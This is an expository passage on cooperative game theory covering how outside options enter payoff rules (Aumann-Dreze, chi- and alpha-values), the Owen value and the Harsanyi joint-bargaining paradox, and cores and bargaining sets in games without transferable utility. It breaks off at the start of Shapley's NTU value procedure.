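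Outside options can raise or lower the stronger player's share. In the voting game from the discussion of the nucleolus, players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each, player 4 has two, and three votes win. If players 2, 3 and 4 form a component, the Aumann-Dreze value gives player 4 a share of 2/3, because players 2 and 3 cannot win without her. The chi-value gives her only 5/9, because those two could also win with player 1. If she instead forms a pair with player 2, her share is 1/2 under the Aumann-Dreze value and 2/3 under the chi-value, which is also her largest possible share in the bargaining set.

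The argument for counting outside options is stronger overall, because a modeller can always remove an invalid option from v, as with the illegal water plant. If every coalition across components earns exactly the sum of what its parts earn in their own components, the Wiese and chi-values both reduce to the Aumann-Dreze value. A modeller cannot make the Aumann-Dreze value count outside options, because it does not depend on the worth of any coalition that includes players from other components. It is still the better choice when members have agreed to reward only what they contribute to their own group, even though they have real offers from elsewhere.

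Neither the Wiese value nor the chi-value reflects what outsiders currently earn. L1's payoff depends on L1's component and on v, but not on how the other players are grouped. In the auxiliary game, a player who recruits outsiders must give them what they get now. Casajus and Kohl defend their simpler approach by arguing that the worth of a component does not depend on the rest of the partition. But a potential partner who already earns a good income elsewhere is a poorer alternative than one who earns nothing, and these formulas treat the two alike. *Nash bargaining, Shapley threats, and outside options* (Casajus and Tutić, 2013) allows for another kind of difference by giving players weights in the chi-value, with versions that treat outside options symmetrically or asymmetrically.

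### The alpha-value

How fully does the chi-value count outside options? In *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions*, Takaaki Abe measures a player's outside claim as the difference between two payoffs:

ω_i = Sh_i − AD_i,

where AD_i is the Aumann-Dreze value. The Shapley value includes what player i adds to coalitions across the whole game, and the Aumann-Dreze value includes only what i adds within the component. The difference is therefore i's share of what coalitions across components produce.

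Abe then lets every member of a component collect his or her claim from each of the others. Player i receives ω_i from player j and pays ω_j in return. The result is the alpha-value:

α_i = AD_i + sum over all j in B of (ω_i − ω_j).

The chi-value has the same form, except that it divides the sum by the number of members. Hence

χ_i = (1/|B|) α_i + (1 − 1/|B|) AD_i.

In a two-player component, the chi-value lies halfway between the alpha-value and the Aumann-Dreze value, but in a ten-player component it includes only a tenth of the full adjustment.

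Abe distinguishes the rules by what happens when a null player leaves a component. The component's worth and the remaining players' contributions stay the same, but each remaining player has one fewer person to collect a claim from. Among rules that satisfy component efficiency, symmetry within components and additivity, only the Aumann-Dreze value leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged, and only the alpha-value lowers each remaining player's payoff by that player's whole outside claim, or raises it if the claim is negative.

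In the gloves game, L1's claim is 11/15 − 1/2 = 7/30 and R1's is 2/15 − 1/2 = −11/30. The difference is 3/5, so the alpha-value gives L1 1/2 + 3/5 = 11/10 and R1 1/2 − 3/5 = −1/10. L1 receives more than the pair earns, and R1 has to make up the difference. R1 would do better alone, so this division is outside the feasible set X_B.

The problem gets worse if a bystander without a glove joins the pair. The component still earns 1, and the Aumann-Dreze value still gives L1 and R1 half each. But L1 now has another person to collect a claim from, so L1's alpha-value rises by 7/30 to 4/3. R1's falls to −7/15, and the bystander gets 2/15. Even the chi-value gives the bystander 2/45, although the bystander contributes nothing.

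In the voting game with the component {2, 3, 4}, the alpha-value gives each member 1/3, although player 4 has twice as many votes as her partners and is more useful to other coalitions. Here the adjustment for outside options cancels her entire advantage, both inside and outside the component.

These results make the alpha-value more useful as a benchmark than as a rule for dividing a component's worth, and they raise doubts about calling it the "full" measure of outside options. Casajus and Kohl describe a family of rules that multiply the outside part of the payoff differences by a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 gives the Aumann-Dreze value, and a weight of 1 gives the chi-value, which counts inside and outside contributions equally. On the same scale, the alpha-value's weight is the size of the component, so in a pair it counts outside contributions twice as much as inside ones.

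### Experiments with bargaining pairs

*Experiments on bilateral bargaining in markets* (Tutic, Pfau and Casajus, 2011) tested several solution concepts in the laboratory. Subjects bargained in pairs in a simple gloves market, and the experimenters, one of whom had invented the chi-value, compared how the pairs divided their proceeds with each concept's predictions. The newly proposed rule for outside options predicted the divisions better than most of the alternatives, though at least one may have done as well or better. This supports the view that scarcity in the wider market affects bargaining within a pair.

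Another market experiment gave less support to value formulas. Otto and Bolle, in *Small Numbers Matching Markets*, studied a market with two players on each side who chose partners and negotiated prices. More than 75 percent of the matches were unstable, and the Shapley value predicted the payoffs no better than the core did.

People with no stake in the outcome also seem to give contributions only partial weight. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2019) asked impartial observers to divide money among players whose combinations earned different amounts. A mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. The chi-value for a matched pair of gloves is also such a mixture, since it adds the same amount to each owner's Shapley value (11/15 and 2/15). But the observers were judging fairness, and a left-glove owner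 with two spare partners available may have less reason to be generous.

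## When the groups are bargaining units instead of final coalitions

The value formulas so far give each component of a partition exactly what it earns by itself. In Guillermo Owen's 1977 model, players form groups, called a priori unions, in order to bargain. All the players then work together and divide v(N), the worth of the all-player coalition. Overall efficiency, x(N) = v(N), replaces component efficiency, so payoffs can be transferred between groups and a group can receive more or less than its own worth.

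Hart and Kurz, quoted in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2010), explain that players might form such groups to bargain as a unit, so that others cannot exploit their individual weaknesses. In their view, the members stay in the game rather than collect their coalition's worth and leave. Hart and Kurz give the example of a negotiator who says, "I will have to check this with my wife/husband".

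In Owen's reading, the structure {1, 2}, {3} means that all three municipalities build the joint plant and save 20, while 1 and 2 negotiate together over their share.

### The Owen value

The Shapley value averages a player's contributions over all orders of arrival. The Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive together, with no outsider between them. In Maschler's 0-8-9 game with the groups {1, 2} and {3}, the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 drop out because player 3 separates the partners. Four orders remain:

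| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.5 |

The final-configuration reading gives (4, 4, 0) for the same partition.

The same payoffs come from using the Shapley value twice:

1. Treat each group as a single player. The resulting game is the quotient game. The pair adds 8 if it arrives first and 9 if it arrives second, so it gets 8.5, and player 3 gets 0.5.
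2. Divide the 8.5 inside the pair. The worth of each member alone is what he or she would get in the game among groups if the partner were absent. Player 1 would share 8 equally with player 3 and get 4, and so would player 2. Each therefore gets 4 plus half of the remaining 0.5.

In *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, He, Shan and Zhou (2025) credit Winter (1992) with verifying that the Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game.

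### Owen's axioms

Owen showed that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms. The Aumann-Dreze value shares three of them: additivity, the null-player axiom and symmetry within groups. The other two are:

1. Efficiency: the payoffs of all the players add up to v(N).
2. Symmetry between groups: two groups that are substitutes in the quotient game get equal totals.

As with the Aumann-Dreze value, we only need to find the payoffs in a single weighted unanimity game, c·u_T. Suppose the members of T, who must all be present to earn c, belong to m different groups. These groups are substitutes in the quotient game, so each gets c/m, which its members in T share equally, and players outside T get 0.

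Maschler's game is 8·u_12 + 8·u_13 + 8·u_23 − 15·u_123. Player 1 gets 4 from the first term, 4 from the second and −15/4 from the last, for a total of 4.25. The Aumann-Dreze value includes only the first term.

Symmetry between groups is the most debatable axiom, because it can give a group of five the same total as a single person. In its place, He and colleagues use a weaker version, together with a condition on when payoffs must stay the same across games. Their version applies only if every player in one group is useless without every player in the other, as large manufacturers and powerful sales channels might be. But it still applies when three players must all agree, so a pair and a single player would each get half.

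A second dispute is about how a group divides its total. Suppose player 1 has nine left gloves, player 2 has nine right gloves and player 3 has one of each. Each matching pair is worth 1. Players 1 and 2 bargain as a unit and get 4.5 each under the Owen value. Then player 4 arrives with one left glove. The total for players 1 and 2 remains 9, but the Owen value gives 4.25 to player 1 and 4.75 to player 2, because player 2 could use the extra left glove if player 1 were absent.

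Calvo and Gutiérrez, whose example this is apart from the specific numbers, argue that partners who join "for better or for worse" should share such changes equally. They favour the two-step Shapley value, which Kamijo introduced in 2009. It gives each player the Aumann-Dreze value plus an equal part of whatever the group gains in the quotient game:

Ψ_i = AD_i + [ Sh(group in the quotient game) − v(group) ] / (number of members).

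In the gloves example, this leaves players 1 and 2 with 4.5 each after player 4 arrives. Like the chi-value, the formula shares a correction equally, but its payoffs add up to v(N).

### What the players must be able to commit to

The Owen payoffs in Maschler's game match an offer that players 1 and 2 could make at lunch. Aumann and Dreze say the two would not risk making it, because player 3 could then tempt one of them away.

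Owen's reading assumes that this cannot happen. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes the members as agreeing, before play begins, to cooperate with outsiders either all together or not at all. If player 3 offers player 1 a share of 5 out of 8, player 1 cannot accept without player 2. The pair can then safely invite player 3, since the pair can still earn 8 if the talks fail. Cooperation with player 3 adds 1, which the pair and player 3 split equally.

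If the groups are final coalitions, players 1 and 2 must instead be able to close their deal, collect the 8 and refuse to reopen it. They need no binding agreement about how to negotiate with player 3, because they do not negotiate with him.

Even on Owen's reading, the members can use outside opportunities in arguments with each other. In the order 3, 1, 2, player 1 adds 8 by joining player 3 without player 2, which the agreement between players 1 and 2 forbids. The order represents an argument about what player 1 could have earned without the agreement. That argument makes sense while the partners are negotiating their agreement, but less so once they have signed it and can no longer deal separately with player 3.

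### When bargaining as a unit hurts

Suppose three players can share 1 if they all agree, and otherwise get nothing. If they bargain separately, each gets 1/3. If players 1 and 2 form a group, the quotient game has two players who need each other, so the group and player 3 get 1/2 each. Player 3 therefore gains without doing anything, while players 1 and 2 drop to 1/4 each.

John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that joining forces can be disadvantageous in this way, a result that became known as the Harsanyi paradox or joint-bargaining paradox. In a game where all n players must agree, if s of them form a group, each member's share falls from 1/n to 1/(s(n − s + 1)). With ten players, five who form a group each get 1/30 instead of 1/10.

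For any three-player game, a single number determines whether players 1 and 2 gain by merging. Let

λ = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).

This is the weight of u_123 when we write the game as a sum of unanimity games. Players 1 and 2 each get a third of it if they bargain separately and a quarter if they bargain as a unit. Merging does not affect their payoffs from the other terms, so it changes each of their payoffs by −λ/12.

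λ also measures how player 3 affects the value of players 1 and 2 to each other. Without player 3, they gain v(12) − v(1) − v(2) by working together. With player 3 present, they gain v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3), and λ is this second amount minus the first. Merging hurts players 1 and 2 if player 3 makes them more complementary and helps them if player 3 makes them less so. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derives a more general condition of this kind for players who let one player control their resources.

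A game has two workers, 1 and 2, and an employer, 3. Nobody earns anything unless the employer hires at least one worker. If the employer hires both, they produce 100.

| Game | λ | Players 1 and 2 separately | As a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to share 1 | 1 | 0.33 each | 0.25 each |
| Maschler's 0-8-9 game | −15 | 3 each | 4.25 each |
| One worker produces 60 | −20 | 23.3 each | 25 each |
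| One worker produces nothing | 100 | 33.3 each | 25 each |

If the employer needs only one worker to produce 60, it can make the two workers compete with each other, and a trade union prevents this. If the employer needs both workers, each can halt production alone, and forming a trade union reduces the number of vetoes the workers hold from two to one.

Players may therefore leave their group if they can. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga let the members of one group choose whether to stay or bargain alone, and everyone then receives their Owen value. Suppose all three players in the unanimity game start as one group with 1/3 each. If player 3 leaves, he gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. Player 1 then gains by leaving too, which returns everyone to 1/3. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that if members switch one at a time, looking only at their immediate gain, they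 always stop at a point where no member gains by switching.

### Giving larger groups more weight

Chae and Heidhues explained the paradox in 2004 by saying that a group gives up its members' separate "rights to talk" in exchange for a single right, which benefits outsiders. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, makes this precise by treating the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal. He had previously shown that a two-stage bargaining procedure leads to the Owen value in a broad class of games:

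1. A randomly chosen member of each group proposes a division, which the other members must accept.
2. One group's proposal is chosen at random, with equal chances for every group, and the other groups must accept it.

A rejection at either stage leads to another round, possibly without the player or group whose proposal failed. In the unanimity game, if players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 3's chance of making the final proposal rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

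Vidal-Puga changes only the chances of proposing in the second stage, making them proportional to group size. Every player then has the same chance of making the final proposal, however the players are grouped. In the unanimity game, the pair gets 2/3, so its members keep their 1/3 each. In Maschler's game, the payoffs become (4⅓, 4⅓, ⅓).

He also applies both procedures to a three-person economy that Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis studied in 2003. Players 1 and 2 can earn 2.5 together if everyone has the same information, but only 2 if they have private information that they cannot credibly share. Under the Owen value, bargaining as a unit raises their payoffs from about 1.22 to 1.25 each in the first case and lowers them from about 1.14 to 1.13 in the second. With size-based chances, each gains 1/32 in both cases.

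In three-player games, each partner's gain under the size-based rule is one twelfth of the sum of what players 1 and 3 gain by working together and what players 2 and 3 gain by working together. Neither amount can be negative in a superadditive game, so the pair never loses. For larger games, Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the paper, shows that the paradox disappears if the game is convex, meaning that a player's contribution never falls as the coalition they join grows.

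Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite a result by Kalai and Samet that supports using group sizes as weights. If the members of each group can produce something only when all of them are present, the ordinary Shapley value gives each group the same total as the weighted Shapley value of the quotient game with weights equal to group sizes. Size is therefore a reasonable weight if every member must sign the final agreement. If one delegate can sign for the whole group, equal weights seem more natural.

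*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) allows for cases in between. Its axioms lead to a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, with α ≥ 0. At α = 0 every group has equal power, and at α = 1 power is proportional to size. If the shares in the unanimity game follow bargaining power, merging hurts the pair whenever α is below 1.

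Weighting by size creates a new problem, because a group can gain by recruiting people who contribute nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 must agree to share 1, and player 2 forms a group with player 3, who is a null player. The rules give the following payoffs:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two-step Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Levy-McLean value with size weights | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
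| Vidal-Puga's value | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1/12 |

The Levy-McLean value, from 1989, keeps the group's weight at 2 even when calculating what player 2 could get without player 3. Vidal-Puga lowers the weight to 1 in that calculation, so player 3 gets credit for the group's extra bargaining power. He defends giving a null player a share with Hart and Kurz's example of the married couple, in which the other side must convince both spouses even if only one contributes anything. This is plausible when player 3 can block the deal. Otherwise, the size-based rules reward player 2 for adding a member who neither contributes anything nor can block the deal.

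### Choosing between the two readings

Which reading to use usually depends on whether the all-player coalition acts and whether money crosses group lines. If both happen, the groups are bargaining units, and if neither does, they are final coalitions. If groups pay each other to stay apart, they have made a joint agreement, and the modeller should include what it earns in v(N).

Owen's reading fits trade unions and employers because production requires both sides and employers pay wages to the unions' members. Vidal-Puga gives wage bargaining as an example, along with tariff talks between countries and negotiations between the states of a federation. He considers the Owen value a good measure in these cases because the groups are fixed, so nobody has to decide whether to bargain alone.

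If two firms merge and a third remains their competitor, the merged firm keeps its own profits and pays nothing to the third. Ferrer, Owen and Valognes therefore follow Aumann and Dreze rather than Hart and Kurz when they model an oligopoly, a market with a few large producers. They let each coalition of firms receive only its own worth.

When parties form a cabinet, the governing parties divide the posts and the opposition gets none, so the government is a final coalition. Each party may still be a bargaining unit made up of its own deputies, but a shared label is not enough to make it one. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga note that the large party groups in the European Parliament usually do not act as single agents, because their members have not committed to the same policies.

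You can check the choice by comparing the sum of the payoffs with what the players actually earn. In the first example in the table below, one worker produces 60 and two together produce 100.

| What the players do | Actual total | Final-configuration total | Owen total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trade union of two workers reaches a deal with the employer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Municipalities 1 and 2 build together, and 3 builds alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
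| Firms 1 and 2 merge in the 0-8-9 game, and firm 3 competes | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The final-configuration reading gives the workers no wages and the employer no profit, because neither side can produce anything alone. Owen's reading assigns the municipalities savings of 10 and the firms earnings of 1, but these gains never occur.

When one group already earns all of v(N), as a majority government does, the modeller cannot detect a mistake from the totals. If player 4, who has two votes in the earlier voting game, forms a government with player 2, who has one, both readings give them the whole prize of 1. But player 4 gets 2/3 of it under the Owen value and only 1/2 under the Aumann-Dreze value, because the Owen value takes into account that she has better alternatives than player 2. So the modeller has to decide directly whether those alternatives should count.

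Owen's reading can also produce a total that is too low. In the earlier game with v(12) = 6, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 5, the Owen value for {1, 2}, {3} is (3, 2.5, −0.5). These payoffs add up to 5, although players 1 and 2 could earn 6 without player 3. Player 3 would also have to pay 0.5 to join a partnership that reduces the total.

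## Working without transferable utility

In a TU game, the modeller adds up the worths of coalitions to find the best partition, and adds up the members' payoffs to see whether a coalition can do better. If players cannot transfer utility to one another, a coalition S has a set V(S) of attainable payoff vectors instead of a single worth, so the modeller has to compare outcomes player by player.

### What a coalition can secure

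The first task is to decide what belongs in V(S). Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, extended stable sets to such games. A year later, Aumann, in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, did the same for the core. He begins with a game in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's strategies, so what S can attain depends on the other players too. He gives two definitions:

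- S is α-effective for a payoff vector if it has a joint strategy that gives each member at least that payoff, whatever the others do.
- S is β-effective for a payoff vector if it can find such a strategy for each thing the others might do. The others cannot keep S from these payoffs, but S may need to know what they are doing.

In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 jointly choose between two actions, A and B, and player 3 chooses between the same two. If everyone chooses A, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1. If everyone chooses B, these payoffs are reversed. If the pair and player 3 choose differently, players 1 and 2 each get 0.

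The pair cannot guarantee 0 for both members. If they ever choose A, even with a small probability, player 3 can choose A and give player 2 an expected loss. If they always choose B, player 3 can choose B and give player 1 a loss. But if they know player 3's strategy, they can do the opposite and get 0 each. This works even if player 3 chooses A with some probability q, because they can choose A with probability 1 − q. They are therefore β-effective for (0, 0) but not α-effective.

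With side payments, the difference would disappear. Players 1 and 2 always get 0 in total, so whoever gained could compensate the other. In general, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the largest total a coalition can guarantee equals the smallest total the others can hold it to, so one number per coalition is enough to describe a TU game.

Coalitions can attain at least as much under the β definition as under the α definition, so they can block at least as many outcomes, and the β-core lies inside the α-core. Aumann justifies the β-core with repeated games. A group that gains by changing its strategy in one round may face retaliation later, but the retaliation works only if the other players can keep the group's payoffs low even as the group adapts. He shows that the β-core is exactly the set of long-run average payoffs from strategies that no coalition would want to deviate from.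 The α definition suits a group that must commit itself before it sees what the others do.

Hart and Kurz later used both definitions to study which partitions are stable. *Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) describes the difference as guaranteeing a gain versus not being prevented from getting it.

### The core for a partition

A payoff vector is feasible under a partition B if each component of B can attain its part of the vector. A coalition S blocks a vector if V(S) contains payoffs that give every member of S more than the vector does. The core for B is the set of feasible vectors that no coalition blocks.

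Consider this three-player game:

| Coalition | What its members can attain |
|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 |
| {1, 2} | any payoffs with x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 12 |
| {1, 3} | any payoffs with x_1 + x_3 ≤ 6 |
| {2, 3} | only (2, 2) |
| {1, 2, 3} | nothing beyond what the partitions above allow |

Suppose players 1 and 2 form a component and player 3 is alone and gets 0. If player 1 got less than 6, he could join player 3, take a little more and leave something for player 3. If player 2 got less than 2, she and player 3 could take 2 each. The core for the partition {1, 2}, {3} therefore runs from (6, 3, 0) to (8, 2, 0).

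Every other way of separating the players has an empty core. Under {1, 3}, {2}, player 1 gets at most 6 and player 2 gets 0, so both would gain by forming {1, 2} and taking 8 and 2. Under {2, 3}, {1}, the payoffs are (0, 2, 2), but players 1 and 2 could get 7 and 2.5 together. If each player is alone, any pair can block.

The auxiliary game that Aumann and Dreze use for one component also works without transferable utility. Shimomura (2021), in *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation*, gives the general definition, which he traces to Peleg in 1985. A subgroup of the component can attain certain payoffs if it can reach them by joining with outsiders who keep what they have now. In the example, player 3 currently gets 0, so player 1 can hire him and keep 6, and player 2 can join him and get 2. These two payoffs are the limits of the core.

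### Why totals rank nothing

The totals in this example depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The payoffs add up to 6 under {1, 3}, {2} and to 4 under {2, 3}, {1}. If we multiply player 2's utility by 10, the first total stays at 6 and the second rises to 22. The payoffs at the ends of the core, (6, 3, 0) and (8, 2, 0), add up to 9 and 10 before the change and to 36 and 28 after it. The change doesn't affect the players' preferences, their options or which outcomes are in the core.

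The TU procedure starts by finding the partition with the largest total, so it doesn't work here. The NTU superadditive cover can replace it. For each coalition S, let V̂(S) contain every payoff vector that S can attain by splitting into subgroups. A vector belongs to the core of the cover if it is in V̂(N) and no coalition S can use V̂(S) to give all its members more.

The core of the cover is the union of the cores for all the partitions:

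1. Let x be in the core for some partition B. It is in V̂(N), because B is one way of splitting N. Suppose a coalition S could use V̂(S) to improve on x. It would do so by splitting into subgroups, and each subgroup could then give all its own members more than x does. That subgroup would block x in the original game, which contradicts the assumption that x is in the core for B.
2. Let x be in the core of the cover. It is in V̂(N), so it is feasible under some partition B. No coalition can improve on x by using V̂(S), which includes everything in V(S), so no coalition blocks x in the original game. Hence x is in the core for B.

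In a TU game, the core for each efficient structure is the whole core of the cover. Without transfers, the core for each structure may be a different part of the cover's core, or it may be empty.

For example, suppose two pianists, 1 and 2, each want to perform with one of two singers, 3 and 4. The possible duos give these payoffs:

| Duo | Pianist's payoff | Singer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 2 | 1 |
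| {2, 4} | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 1 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 2 |

The structure {1, 3}, {2, 4} gives (2, 2, 1, 1), and {1, 4}, {2, 3} gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Neither structure can produce the other's payoffs, but both payoff vectors are in the core. No coalition blocks the first because both pianists have their favourite partners, and none blocks the second because both singers have theirs.

Shimomura gives an example in which the structure with all players together is efficient but has an empty core. A couple can get 3 each by spending Sunday together, while their friend gets 0. If the friend joins them, all three get 2. The totals are equal, and neither outcome is better for everyone. But the couple can block (2, 2, 2), and nobody can block (3, 3, 0). If payoffs were transferable, the group of three could also choose (3, 3, 0).

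Finding one efficient structure and solving for its core is therefore not enough. Dynamic programming can still build V̂(S) from smaller coalitions, but it has to store a frontier of payoff vectors for each coalition instead of a single number.

Lotteries may also enlarge the set of payoffs the players can reach together. A coin toss between (8, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) gives expected payoffs of (4, 2, 1), which no single partition allows. If the three players can agree to such a lottery, its expected payoffs belong in V(123). Including them would not change the core of this game, because the expected payoffs from every lottery over partitions satisfy x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 12, and players 1 and 2 can already reach that limit by themselves.

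Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core. The cover is balanced if, whenever every coalition in a balanced collection can attain its part of a payoff vector, that vector is feasible under some partition. Balancedness is necessary and sufficient for a non-empty core in TU games, but only sufficient in NTU games. In the main example, all three pairs can attain their parts of (4, 2, 2), but the vector is not feasible under any partition, so the cover is not balanced even though the core is non-empty.

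Le Breton and colleagues studied TU games in which every balanced collection of effective coalitions contains a partition. This condition also guarantees a non-empty core without transferable utility, because if every coalition in a balanced collection can attain its part of a payoff vector, so can every coalition in the partition it contains. Communication networks without cycles satisfy the condition, so they guarantee a non-empty core here too.

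### When the group fixes everyone's payoff

In many groups, members care about who else belongs. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, gave each player a utility that depends on what they consume and which coalition they are in. In the limiting case, now called a hedonic game, only the coalition matters. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) studied this case, as did Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*.

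In a hedonic game, players have nothing to divide, so each partition has exactly one payoff vector. A partition is core-stable if there is no coalition that all its members would prefer to their current components.

There may be no such partition. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, use a three-player example with these payoffs:

| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
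|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2 | – |
| {2, 3} | – | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | – | 3 |

A player alone gets 0. Suppose for now that the three players cannot all work together. If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 2 prefers to join player 3, who is alone and accepts. Player 3 then prefers player 1, who is now alone. Once players 1 and 3 form a pair, player 1 prefers player 2, and the cycle starts again. If all the players are alone, any pair can block that partition.

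Several conditions rule out such cycles.

**Top coalitions.** Banerjee and colleagues require every group of players to contain a coalition that all its members like at least as much as any other coalition within the group. We can then build a stable partition by forming such a coalition, removing its members and repeating with the remaining players. The members of the first coalition will not join a blocking coalition because they cannot do better. The members of the second could do better only with someone from the first, and so on. The cycle above fails this condition because each player's favourite partner prefers someone else.

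Equal sharing satisfies the condition because every player then prefers coalitions with a higher worth per member, so the coalition with the highest worth per member is a top coalition. Maschler's 0-8-9 game has an empty core when pairs can divide the 8 freely, but equal sharing makes {1, 2}, {3} stable with payoffs of (4, 4, 0).

**Ordinal balance.** Bogomolnaia and Jackson adapt Scarf's condition to preferences. For every balanced collection of coalitions, some partition must put each player in a coalition they like at least as much as the worst of their own coalitions in the collection. In the cycle, each player gets at least 2 from any of their coalitions in the collection of three pairs, but any partition into a pair and a single player leaves the single player with 0.

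**Two-sided matching.** If the only possible coalitions are single players and pairs with one member from each side, as with the pianists and singers, a stable partition always exists. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1962 with a procedure in which one side makes offers and the other keeps the best offer received so far.

**Symmetric additive preferences.** Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of the values they assign to their companions, and any two players value each other equally. Bogomolnaia and Jackson show that some partition is then Nash stable, meaning that no single player wants to move to another component or live alone. Whenever a player gains by moving, the total value of all pairs in the same component rises by the same amount. Since there are finitely many partitions, the moves must eventually stop.

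The sum is a valid guide here because the two members of each pair value each other on the same scale. But a Nash-stable partition can still give a group of players reason to leave together. Suppose players 1 and 2 value each other at 2, as do 3 and 4. Players 1 and 3 value each other at 3, as do 2 and 4, while the players in the other two pairs value each other at −5. Under the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4}, everyone gets 2, and anyone who moved to the other pair would get 3 − 5 = −2. No player gains by moving alone, but players 1 and 3 could leave together and get 3 each.

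### Objections without transfers

The definitions of objections and counter-objections do not require adding players' payoffs, so they apply directly to NTU games, but the guarantee that the bargaining set is non-empty does not carry over. Peleg (1963), in *Bargaining sets of cooperative games without side payments*, proved that the set is non-empty for games of pairs and gave an example of another NTU game in which it is empty.

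The three-player game with x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 12 shows what can go wrong:

- **Players 1 and 2 form a pair.** The bargaining set is the same as the core. If player 1 gets less than 6, player 2 cannot answer his objection through player 3, because she gets more than 3 and could get only 2 with him. If player 2 gets less than 2, player 1 gets more than 8 and could get at most 6 with player 3.
- **Players 1 and 3 form a pair.** The core is empty, but the bargaining set contains (6, 0, 0). Player 3 can threaten to join player 2 and give her 2, but player 1 can offer her the same and keep 8. If player 3 got more than 0, player 1 could offer player 2 a payoff of 3, which player 3 could not match.
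- **Players 2 and 3 form a pair.** Player 2 can object to (2, 2) by proposing 7 for player 1 and 2.5 for herself. Player 3 would need 9 to match that offer and keep his 2, but he and player 1 have only 6. In a TU game, player 3 could give up part of his share until the objection lost its force. Here the pair can attain only (2, 2), so the bargaining set for this partition is empty.

Aumann's general model assumes that a coalition can always attain less than it does now. Under that assumption, (0, 2, 0) would pass the test in the third case. Player 3 would have only what he could get alone, so he could answer any objection by leaving. But he would have to throw away 2 units that nobody else could use. A modeller who allows such waste should check that the solution does not depend on it.

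Billera studied the existence problem in *Existence of general bargaining sets for cooperative games without side payments* (1970). He had also proposed a simple version of the bargaining set in his 1968 dissertation, but left open whether it could be empty. *An Ordinal Bargaining Set for Games Without Side Payments* (1976) proves that this version is never empty.

Andreu Mas-Colell's version of the bargaining set lets a coalition object to the whole proposal, instead of having one player object to another. A second coalition may then counter the objection. Shimomura proves that this set is non-empty for at least one partition of every NTU game if the individually rational payoffs are bounded and the attainable sets are closed. Payoffs in the set may still be inefficient.

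His example has four researchers, Alex, Billie, Cameron and Darian, arranged in a circle. All four can work together and get 1.5 each. Any three can choose between two plans, which give them (6, 4, 1) or (3, 5, 2) in their order around the circle. Smaller groups give their members 0.5 each. Alex, Billie and Cameron can object to the equal payoffs of 1.5 by choosing (3, 5, 2), and no other group can match what they promise. The larger payoffs from three-person teams are also open to objections that nobody can answer. When Darian works alone and the others form a team, the only payoffs that pass the test give each team member at most 1 and Darian at most 0.5, so all four could do better by working together.

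The difficulty arises because two players' options with different partners can cross, meaning that neither option is better for both players. For example, Alex and Billie can reach (3, 5) with Cameron if he gets 1.5, or (5, 2) with Darian if she gets 1.5. In a TU game, such options never cross, because the coalition with more to share after paying its partners can give both players more. Shimomura proves that if options do not cross at efficient payoff vectors, some partition has an efficient outcome in the bargaining set.

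In some games, the choice between the core and a bargaining set does not matter. Peleg and Sudhölter (2015) show in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* that both the original bargaining set and Mas-Colell's version equal the core under two NTU forms of convexity, provided no part of a coalition's payoff frontier is level.

The kernel and the nucleolus are harder to adapt, because the excess v(S) − x(S) requires a common unit. Serrano and Shimomura proposed a replacement for the kernel in 1998, which Vohra and Ray describe. For any two players, with everyone else's payoff held fixed, each player's fallback is the most that player could get by joining a coalition without the other. The two players' payoffs must then be the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over these fallbacks. In TU games, this method gives the prekernel, a version of the kernel that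 doesn't require individual rationality.

The same idea applies to the component {1, 2}. Player 1 could get 6 with player 3, and player 2 could get 2. Maximising (x_1 − 6)(x_2 − 2) along x_1 + 2x_2 = 12 gives (7, 2.5), the midpoint of the core. If we multiply player 2's utility by 10, the solution becomes (7, 25), which is the same outcome in different units.

### Values on either reading of the partition

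If the groups are final coalitions, the modeller can apply an NTU value separately inside each component, as the Aumann-Dreze value does in TU games. Shapley proposed a method for finding such a value in 1969:

1. Choose a positive weight for each player and multiply that player's utility by it.
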